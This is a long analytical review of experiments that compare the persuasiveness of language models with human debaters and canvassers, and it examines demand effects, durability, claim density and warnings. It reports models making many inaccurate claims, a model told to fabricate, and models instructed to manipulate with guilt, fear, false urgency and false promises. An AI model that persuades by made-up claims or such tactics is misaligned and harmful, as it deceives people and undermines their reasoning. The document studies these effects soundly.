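The researchers also ran a tournament to find out whether the public includes a few exceptional persuaders. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people competed in 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. Those with the highest estimated ability advanced, and competitors were told only whether they had got through. Roughly the top tenth were invited to the main experiment, and 87 took part. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models, which averaged about £8.

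The 56 elite debaters had the same prizes and bonus scheme. They included four world champions and had competed for almost nine years on average. They chose the issues by voting for the positions they expected to argue best, and all the other persuaders had to use those issues. Each debater had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations.

The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, could win the same prizes and received the issues a week in advance.

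| Persuaders | Conversations | Effect against control, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All four leads are much larger than chance would explain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead over the debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. The models led on each of the ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed their partner's position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups.

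The differences between the human groups are harder to interpret. The 1.1-point difference between debaters and tournament winners could easily be due to chance, since samples of about 1,000 are too small to detect it reliably. The 2.5-point difference between tournament winners and the public may be real, but talent is only one possible cause, because the winners were also paid better, had more notice and had practice from about 13 conversations.

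None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average of 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. However, the individual estimates are imprecise. A debater had about 18 conversations in the first experiment, which leaves a margin of error of about 8 points either way, given the spread assumed earlier. The researchers therefore used a method that pulls extreme individual results towards the group's average. When they repeated the analysis without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every human were as persuasive as the models. So there may be a human who can match these models, but such people are probably rare in the groups the study tested.

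Some conditions favoured the models. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using text written by a model, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. In a real campaign, a canvasser could paste in prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so we cannot tell from the results how a model would compare with a friend or a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

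### Whether coaching helps

The researchers invited the debaters back for coaching because board-game players have improved by studying machines that beat them, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a tool that let them talk with the model and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the model would have written in their place at any point. The debaters then argued the same issues again for the same rewards.

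With coaching, the persuaders wrote messages that were about 10 words (19 per cent) longer and made more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the study does not establish whether coaching made them more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the models but did not close it. The debaters trailed the models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The table's figure of 4.6 is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the models' average over three experiments.) The interval around 4.1 runs from 2.5 to 5.7, which is strong evidence that a gap remained. The evidence that coaching narrowed the gap is weaker, because the debaters' own improvement accounts for only about half of the 1.9-point reduction and may be zero.

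The researchers also did not randomly assign debaters to be coached. The debaters who returned had more practice and preparation than the first time, and 13 of the original 56 did not return. Any improvement could have come from those differences. A cleaner test would bring all the debaters back, coach a random half of them and give the others the same amount of ordinary practice.

### Why an earlier average was close to zero

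*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) averages the results of experiments that directly compared models with human persuaders. Seven experiments met its criteria, and they provided 12 separate results from 17,422 participants.

Studies use different scales, so a meta-analysis expresses each difference as a fraction of the standard deviation. The measure here is Hedges' *g*, which includes a small correction for sample size. A positive *g* means that models persuaded better than humans. The average was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average is a 0.6-point lead for models, and the interval runs from a 1.4-point lead for humans to a 2.8-point lead for models. The leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points in the 2026 comparison fall well outside that range.

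An average near zero can occur even when the models are persuasive, because it measures the difference between their effect and that of human persuaders. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Messages from a model changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, and human-written messages worked about as well.

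The average also combines very different studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Several differences could explain why the newer comparison favours the models.

The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 results came from older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven results came from people reading a single message. The studies also measured different outcomes, and some asked readers how effective a message seemed rather than measuring whether their own opinions changed.

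Hölbling and colleagues tried to test some of these explanations. The model, the format and the subject made no significant difference when analysed separately. When the researchers analysed all three together, models did much better in conversation than in single messages. But the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

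Format probably explains much of the discrepancy. Comparing messages of about the same length from a person and a model prevents the model from writing more in the same time. In the 2026 experiments, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length. Format cannot be the only cause, because five of the meta-analysis's results came from conversations. But the older average mostly describes weaker models under conditions that suited human writers, and is a poor guide to how current models perform in a long text conversation.

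### What an average effect leaves open

The regression gives the same *b* of 10 points whether every persuadee moved up by 10, a fifth moved up by 50 while the rest stayed where they were, or 60 per cent moved up by 20 and another 20 per cent moved down by 10. Researchers can compare groups of people to look for such differences. In the 2026 experiments, the models' lead was 8.7 points among persuadees who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly supportive. This may not show that opponents are easier to persuade, since people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

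The average also doesn't distinguish between points gained from the argument about stopping distances, the invented survey or a demand effect. Random assignment shows that something about talking with the persuader raised the ratings, but it can't identify the cause because the parts of the conversation weren't varied separately. It also can't show why the models outperformed the debaters, since the two groups differed in speed, style and accuracy as well as in the quality of their arguments.

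Asking people what convinced them does not establish which tactics worked. In their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about 14 things their partner might have done, such as providing information or prompting them to make a plan. People rated the model above the canvassers on all 14. The researchers caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, in which case they are weak evidence of which tactic worked.

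Comparing conversations after they end can also mislead. Someone who is already curious about speed limits may ask more questions, receive more facts in reply and be more willing to change her mind. Her conversation would then contain many facts and end in a large shift, even if the facts had no effect. To find out how much the invented survey contributed, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a persuader that leaves it out.

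## Whether a changed answer is a changed opinion

An experiment could show that the invented survey raised Ruth's rating without showing that it changed her opinion. She may have wanted to help the researchers or to be polite to the model. Online panels also contain automated respondents, which have no opinions to change. A control group removes only some of these errors.

### Errors that survive a control group

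People who give an unusual first rating tend to give a more ordinary second one, an effect called regression to the mean. This matters most when researchers look only at people who opposed a policy at first, because many of them gave a first rating that was unusually low for them. Initial opponents in the control group show the same upward drift from this effect, so subtracting their change removes the error.

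A different problem is the wish to appear consistent, which makes the study underestimate the model's effect. Ruth remembers picking 35 and may hesitate to jump to 60 even if the model has convinced her. People in the control group feel no such conflict because their opinions have barely moved. Researchers can check for this by skipping the first rating for a random subset of participants. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded that asking twice does little harm and recommended the practice. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* challenges this conclusion because it rests on six experiments, all using convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

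Politeness shifts ratings towards the persuader's position. After ten pleasant minutes, Ruth may feel that leaving her answer unchanged would be rude. The control chat may be just as pleasant, but it is about gardening, so it gives people no polite reason to change their answer about speed limits. Comparing the persuader with the control therefore does not remove the effect of politeness. Comparing two persuaders would remove it if people felt equally polite towards both. In the donation experiment of the 2026 comparison with human experts, people rated the model as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so they may not have felt equally polite towards both.

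Selective drop-out can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the three opinion experiments of that comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 4.3 and 5.0 per cent of persuadees after matching them with a partner. In the first two, people paired with a human dropped out more often than people paired with a model. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which show how much unequal drop-out could affect the result. If 97 of every 100 people stay with the model and 94 with the human, the researchers remove the extra 3 from the model's group. They do this once with the people who gave the highest final ratings and once with those who gave the lowest. The models' lead remained above zero even in the less favourable calculation.

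Automated respondents can shrink or inflate the measured effect of persuasion, depending on how they answer. A program that clicks at random behaves the same way in both groups, so it dilutes a real effect but cannot create one. If a tenth of respondents are such programs, a 10-point effect is measured as 9 points. A language model used to complete surveys for money is a worse problem. It may respond to the persuader's messages as a persuaded person would, while nothing in the control chat would prompt it to change its rating. The resulting difference between the groups looks like human persuasion.

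Hackenburg and colleagues used a bot-detection service and an attention check in their petition experiments. In the comparison with experts, they disabled copying and pasting and had GPT-4 screen participants for engagement. These measures should catch simple scripts and careless people but may miss a program that can hold a conversation and type its own replies.

### Telling participants the expected result

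Demand effects also survive the comparison with a control group. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) show why in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the control group

If Ruth's group adds 4 points to please the researchers and the control group adds none, a true effect of 6 points is measured as 10 points. Randomisation cannot prevent this because people learn from the treatment what the researchers hope to find. The error cancels if both groups add 4 points.

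Researchers cannot observe these demand effects directly, so de Quidt and colleagues create larger ones on purpose. They tell some participants that they expect high answers and others that they expect low ones. In a persuasion experiment, the average ratings might look like this:

| | "We expect higher ratings" | "We expect lower ratings" |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 56 | 51 |
| Control chat | 45 | 43 |

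The smallest plausible effect is the lowest treated average minus the highest control average, 51 − 45 = 6. The largest is 56 − 43 = 13. The true effect should lie between 6 and 13 points, assuming that people on average go along with the stated expectation rather than defy it, and that they learn at least as much about the researchers' wishes from the statement as they could have guessed from the study itself.

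De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on about 19,000 participants in 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. When the researchers said only that they expected people to choose more or less than usual, choices under the two versions differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When they said "You will do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the average difference was 0.6.

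With a standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed earlier, these gaps are about 4 and 18 points. Suppose the gap is the same in the treated and control groups, and answers without any such statement fall midway between the two versions. A measured effect of 10 points could then reflect a true effect from 6 to 14 points with the milder wording, but from −8 to 28 with the stronger one. So it matters which wording is closer to a persuasion experiment.

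The milder wording seems closer to Ruth's situation, since nobody told her that agreeing would be a favour. But she had read that the study was about how AI changes minds, and then spent ten minutes with a model that argued for one side. She would hardly learn anything new from a sentence about what the researchers expect. The second assumption may therefore only just hold, and the range of 6 to 14 points could be too narrow.

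### How far the reassuring results apply

Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for demand effects in political surveys in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected. In one design, the researchers asked people whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether the country was a democracy. Telling participants the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it in any of the five designs.

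Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the offer raised the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. The offer had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey company. So some participants can produce the result researchers want, but they don't seem to do so without an incentive.

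They also estimated how much participants who guessed the hypothesis on their own might have distorted the ordinary results. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed a 6-point larger effect in the next, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if it were entirely a demand effect, it would inflate the average result by only 2 or 3 points. An error of that size could account for all of a 2-point effect but less than a third of a 10-point one.

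The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses the researcher Gaurav Sood's objection that participants in these experiments may have ignored the stated hypothesis because they were not paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson's own data partly support him, since many participants could not identify the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. Inattention is less likely to stop participants in a persuasion experiment from giving the answer they think researchers want, because someone who has exchanged messages with a model for ten minutes has almost certainly noticed which side it was on.

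Later evidence is less open to this objection. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on Prolific, the website that supplied persuadees for the comparison with human experts. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), also concludes that the likely impact of these effects is limited. However, most of this research uses short tasks that don't involve a ten-minute argument with the participant.

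Experiments that warn people about a persuasive chatbot come closer to testing whether a changed answer reflects a changed opinion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy, under one of three levels of disclosure. Disclosing its persuasive intent reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also reduced it. If participants had mainly been trying to show the opinion change they thought the researchers wanted, telling them about the persuasion should have increased the effect.

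Yet a warned participant might guess that the researchers hope the warning works, and resist to please them. For a cleaner test, researchers could have everyone talk with the same persuader, but tell one randomly assigned group that they expect large changes and another that they expect small ones.

An honest answer can still mislead if the question is too narrow. In earlier research on conspiracy theories, participants explained what they believed and why, then rated their belief in a model-written summary of their account. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that such a summary often includes the person's evidence. People who give up one piece of evidence may therefore lower their rating while still believing in the conspiracy. A control group does not remove this problem, because its members have no reason to give up that evidence. The study therefore includes versions that use a more general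 summary, ask for the belief rating before people set out their evidence, or tell people in advance that the model will try to change their minds.

### Asking again months later

An answer changed only out of politeness towards a chatbot should not stay changed for months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the persuadees from their comparison with human experts to answer the same questions again. About 4,000 people had taken part in the three opinion experiments, and 2,782 of them answered again, five to ten months after their conversations.

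| Persuaders | Immediate effect, in points | Effect 5–10 months later, in points | 95 per cent interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, an effect that lasts this long is unlikely to be purely an artefact. Someone who gave a false answer to be polite would have little reason to repeat it ten months later, with no persuader present. She might have remembered supporting the policy and wanted to stay consistent, but probably few people remember a single slider rating for that long.

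However, the later effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. About three in ten persuadees did not respond to it. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with models and with humans, and the models' lead remained after correcting for drop-out. These results support the comparison between models and humans more directly than they support the size of either effect against the control group.

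If real opinion changes do not grow over time, they account for at least about 1.9 points of the original effect, the amount that remained later. The other 11 points could be opinion changes that faded, or politeness. Human persuaders may also have won more than polite agreement, since their later effect could be as high as 1.9 points, a quarter of the original.

The models' lead over human persuaders is harder to dismiss as a demand effect than their effect relative to the control group. Persuadees were not told whether their partner was a person or a model, and both kinds of partner argued for the same policies. If the wish to please the researchers added the same number of points in both groups, it would not affect the difference between them. But it could inflate the models' lead if their longer, more detailed arguments made people think the researchers expected a bigger change. The lead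 fell to 1.5 points at the follow-up, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

Earlier studies followed people up much sooner. *Levers* did so after one month, and a 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs by Costello, Pennycook and Rand did so after two. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgment persisted for 14 days. An effect can look durable at these intervals and still be mostly gone by the following year. If the models' 12.9-point effect had shrunk by the same proportion each month, reaching 1.9 points after ten months, about 10.7 points would have remained after the first month.

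If the measured effect fell sharply in the first few days, that would suggest participants had answered out of politeness, though people also forget quickly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that most of a chatbot's effects had weakened by the second wave of questions. The researchers say this could reflect either short-lived opinion change or answers shaped by the setting, and they treat the immediate results as upper limits on lasting change. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to vary what participants think the researchers expect, then question them again at several intervals.

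### Signing real petitions

Another way to check ratings is to see what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults for two petition experiments, each of which covered eight causes, including animal welfare and child poverty. After a conversation lasting about seven minutes, participants could sign a petition on a separate website, where they also had to agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

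Talking with a persuader raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control chat on a neutral subject. In the first experiment, it also raised donations from a bonus payment by an average of 8 pence.

Signing a petition takes more commitment than moving a slider, so it is a harder way to please a researcher, but it is still open to demand effects. Participants signed immediately after the conversation, in a study that was paying them, and the whole exchange had led up to the request. The control group received the same request, which controls for any general urge to comply, but only the treated group had just had a conversation with a model aimed at getting them to sign. De Quidt and colleagues' results also show that demand effects can persist when the stakes are real, since their participants responded strongly to the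 request for a favour even when choosing how to use real money or effort.

Signatures would be better evidence that ratings reflect opinions if the persuaders that raised ratings most also won the most signatures. There was no sign of this in either experiment. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second.

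These correlations are imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relationship remains possible. The first interval is probably too narrow, because the 15 conditions were combinations of only five models and three types of conversation, so they were not fully independent. Errors in measuring each condition's effect also push the correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, but with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could easily shift the difference between two strategies by 4 points.

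Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that ratings and signatures measure different things. Instructing a model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst of the eight for winning signatures. Persuaders changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among people who did. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from people who already agreed and only needed prompting to sign. The signatures show that conversation affected behaviour, but they can't confirm that people who moved from opposition to support meant what they said.

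In the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on petition support and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. Fifteen conditions were thus enough to detect a strong relationship where one existed. But learning and support were both self-reported, so part of the 0.87 correlation could come from polite people rating both highly.

### Giving money away

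In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers recruited from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. They chose that charity to give the canvassers the best chance. They instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, each persuadee decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

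People who talked with the model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence had a 95 per cent interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Talking with the model led more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Any wish to look generous was probably present in all three groups, so it would explain the difference only if talking with the model strengthened it more than talking with a canvasser.

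About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

The first donations may still have been sincere, since someone can be moved by an appeal, give money and feel no urge to give again months later. But a lasting effect helps to rule out a pure artefact in the opinion ratings, and the donations lack that evidence. The sums were also small, and participants were paid to stay and listen, which is one reason to look at evidence from outside the survey, such as an eight-week field experiment. Fundraisers may care little whether a donor's enthusiasm lasts, but an opinion poll taken right after such a conversation would overstate how many people still held the new view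 months later.

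## Experiments that separate arguments from other influences

Several teams have run experiments that vary or measure one factor in persuasion at a time. Most of their questions were political and had no agreed right answer, so the researchers couldn't check whether a persuader led people to the truth. They had to infer from the pattern of effects what people were responding to.

### Slowing the model down

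When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with human experts, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while a model's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. For their second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the model restricted to roughly a debater's length and speed.

They delayed each of its replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target every day:

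new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned data already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first 40 per cent of the data, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. The final average was 55 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Turns per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted model |
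|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | – |
| Restricted model | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The restricted model only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the restricted and unrestricted versions had about the same number of turns, so extra turns do not explain why the unrestricted version did better.

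This is good evidence that the limit removed the model's advantage, but the limit changed several things at once. A model limited to 55 words has to drop most of its facts and has less room for compliments, examples and explanation. The long wait may also have made people lose interest or given them time to think of objections. Separating these causes would take two more versions of the model, one that writes short messages instantly and one that writes long messages slowly.

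On 0–100 scales, the limit lowered people's ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people found the restricted model more human. They seem to have noticed the loss of information more than any loss of warmth. However, people who were less convinced for some other reason might also have rated the arguments as weaker.

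### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from claim density. Their unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) could account for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect (*R*² = 0.89). Claim counts would explain far less of the variation in how much individual people changed their minds.

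The researchers also tested whether length or a confident tone explained the models' lead. When they analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. A confident tone did not explain the lead, because the models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though they also used fewer hedges.

The restricted model's tie with the coached debaters fits the claim-density account badly. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about 3 claims to 4.6. The restricted model made about 12, more than twice as many. If going from 37 claims to 12 reduces persuasion by 4.2 points, the same logarithmic relationship predicts a further drop of 3.6 points from 12 claims to 4.6. The interval around the tie rules out a gap that large. Either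 the debaters had some strength that a count of claims does not capture, or the number of claims matters less than the 13 averages suggest.

*Levers* randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, so it provides firmer evidence that asking for information makes a model more persuasive. With the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can", models moved opinion by 8.3 points. With instructions to provide facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more. The next-best strategy was only 1.4 points better than the plain instruction. Two strategies from persuasion research did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

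In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, losing 25 claims would have lowered the restricted model's persuasive effect by 7.5 points instead of 4.2. Each extra claim may therefore add less than the one before, although the two studies may have counted claims differently. The researchers also randomized the instruction, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may choose more relevant points or organise them better, as well as making more of them.

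### How accurate the claims are

*Levers* used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy.

Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 was less accurate under the information instructions. Its share of accurate claims fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. AISI suggests that a model asked for more facts may run out of reliable ones and start producing weaker material. Newer models were sometimes less accurate than older ones. In one experiment, the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

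In the conditions that the researchers predicted would persuade best, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. Participants in the conditions predicted to persuade best therefore heard roughly 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with averages of 4.7 and 0.9 across all conditions. This is about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

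It is harder to establish whether the inaccurate claims contributed to the persuasion. The version of Llama that the researchers told to fabricate was no more persuasive than the one with ordinary information instructions. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher. The two groups of participants therefore read nearly the same mixture of true and false claims, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of false claims even if there was one.

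The comparison with human experts provides indirect evidence that false claims persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effects less well (*R*² of 0.75) than the number of all claims (0.89). If people had ignored the inaccurate claims, leaving them out of the count should not have made the prediction worse. With only 13 groups, this difference is weak evidence by itself. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and with people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

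These are correlations, but together they suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one when the listener cannot check it. A persuader that relies on such claims is exploiting the judge in the sense used here, even if it does not aim to deceive.

### Whether people weigh claims or count them

The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that these findings are good news. Models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, not by using secret words that make people believe things. Evidence and arguments also work better than the tricks that psychologists have catalogued. Stafford accepts that a model might make up its facts, but expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. He points out that books full of lies have existed for centuries, and people have not come to believe whatever they read.

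His argument depends on people finding out when a model is wrong. The participants in these experiments mostly did not, so the correction would have to come from elsewhere, such as journalists, fact-checkers or events that contradict the claim. Those may correct a claim about a famous politician, but they are less likely to correct a claim about a survey of 12,000 drivers that a model mentioned once in a private conversation.

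People may instead take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining each one. This shortcut makes some sense when the persuader is human, because someone who can list a dozen facts about speed limits from memory has probably studied the subject and is more likely to be right about it. But a model can produce a dozen facts for either side in seconds, so their number is very weak evidence of which side is right. Ruth is therefore easy to exploit if she judges a model's case by the same shortcut she uses with a traffic engineer.

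Hackenburg and colleagues mention a third possibility, that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the one argument that convinces a particular person. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. The small effect of personalisation in *Levers* counts slightly against the third, because knowing about someone should help a model find the right argument. However, the models knew little more than people's demographic details, politics and initial reasons.

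Other findings from the comparison with experts are also ambiguous. The models' lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This may be because people who know less have more to learn, or because they are less able to tell a strong argument from a weak one. The researchers also considered whether long, rapid messages left people too little time to think of objections. Opinions formed that way should fade quickly. At the follow-up, 14 per cent of the models' original effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans', but the human figure is too imprecise to settle the question.

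A better test would hold the number of claims fixed and vary their relevance. Suppose four versions of Ruth's persuader use only true facts and write messages of equal length. Strong facts, such as how stopping distance depends on speed, bear directly on the policy. Weak facts, such as the year the town put up its first speed sign, are about the same subject but give no reason to change the limit.

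| Facts in the conversation | If people weigh the facts | If people count the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 strong | Largest effect | Large effect |
| 4 strong and 8 weak | Same as 4 strong | Large effect |
| 4 strong | Moderate effect | Small effect |
| 12 weak | Almost no effect | Large effect |

The second and fourth rows would be decisive. Someone would still have to sort the facts, but this is easier than judging whether the policy is good, because people on both sides can agree that the date of a sign is irrelevant. To test the third explanation, the researchers could ask people beforehand which considerations matter most to them, then give one random group only the strong fact that matches their answer. If that fact worked as well as all 12, the main benefit of giving 12 would be a better chance of including it.

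### Manipulative tactics and their results

Google DeepMind's human study compared a model instructed to manipulate with one that had the same goal but no such instructions. Akbulut and colleagues separately measure harm in the process, which occurs whenever a model tries to subvert someone's reasoning, and harm in the outcome, which occurs if the person then believes or does something against their own interests.

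To measure the process, the researchers had a language model search the transcripts for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They checked its judgments using 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers and others from experts and their own team. To measure the outcome, they recorded whether participants strengthened or reversed their initial view, and whether they then acted on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, investment funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only afterwards. The control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking with a model.

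On public policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but did not detectably increase the model's influence. In the other two subjects, they increased its influence on some measures. In finance, where participants divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, the model with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing views than the other version did, but it did not reverse more views or persuade more people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more people's preferences between two supplements than either the other version or the cards did.

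These results do not show which tactics worked, if any. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the counting method only there. The version of the model without manipulative instructions was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive people, so its weaker results in health could reflect fewer false statements rather than fewer appeals to fear. An experiment that switched one tactic on and off and kept every other instruction the same would be more informative.

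The list of tactics also doesn't include selective use of evidence. All groups in the study, including the control group, received one-sided information. Ruth's persuader could leave out the two inconvenient towns and still get a perfect score for avoiding manipulation.

### Warning people about the persuader

If people resist a persuader after being warned about it, they may have been vulnerable to exploitation before. The evidence on whether warnings work is mixed.

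Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues studied biased writing assistants in a March 2026 *Science Advances* paper. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Some received suggestions from a program that the researchers had biased towards one side. When one participant typed "In my view", for example, the program completed the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

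People who received such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the program's position on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward it. About three-quarters of recipients called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions influenced people more than similar static text did, and telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

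*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that a short warning cut persuasion by 48 per cent. The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, covers two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked with a model that argued about politics. The warning explained that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side their model would take, but this made no detectable difference.

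The researchers got the figure of 48 per cent by calculating a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then averaging the percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning lowered attitude change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning. The two figures can differ this much because the model moved people far more on some topics than on others. The model usually argued against people's initial views, so the 8.4 points may also include some regression to the mean. A quarter could therefore understate how much of the real persuasion the warning prevented.

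DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found a reduction of similar size. They asked 2,144 Americans to talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing political party, which reduced the change in their beliefs by 23 per cent. A stronger version, which added true information about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced it by 28 per cent. Both messages reduced it significantly more than an even-handed warning that AI systems may be biased.

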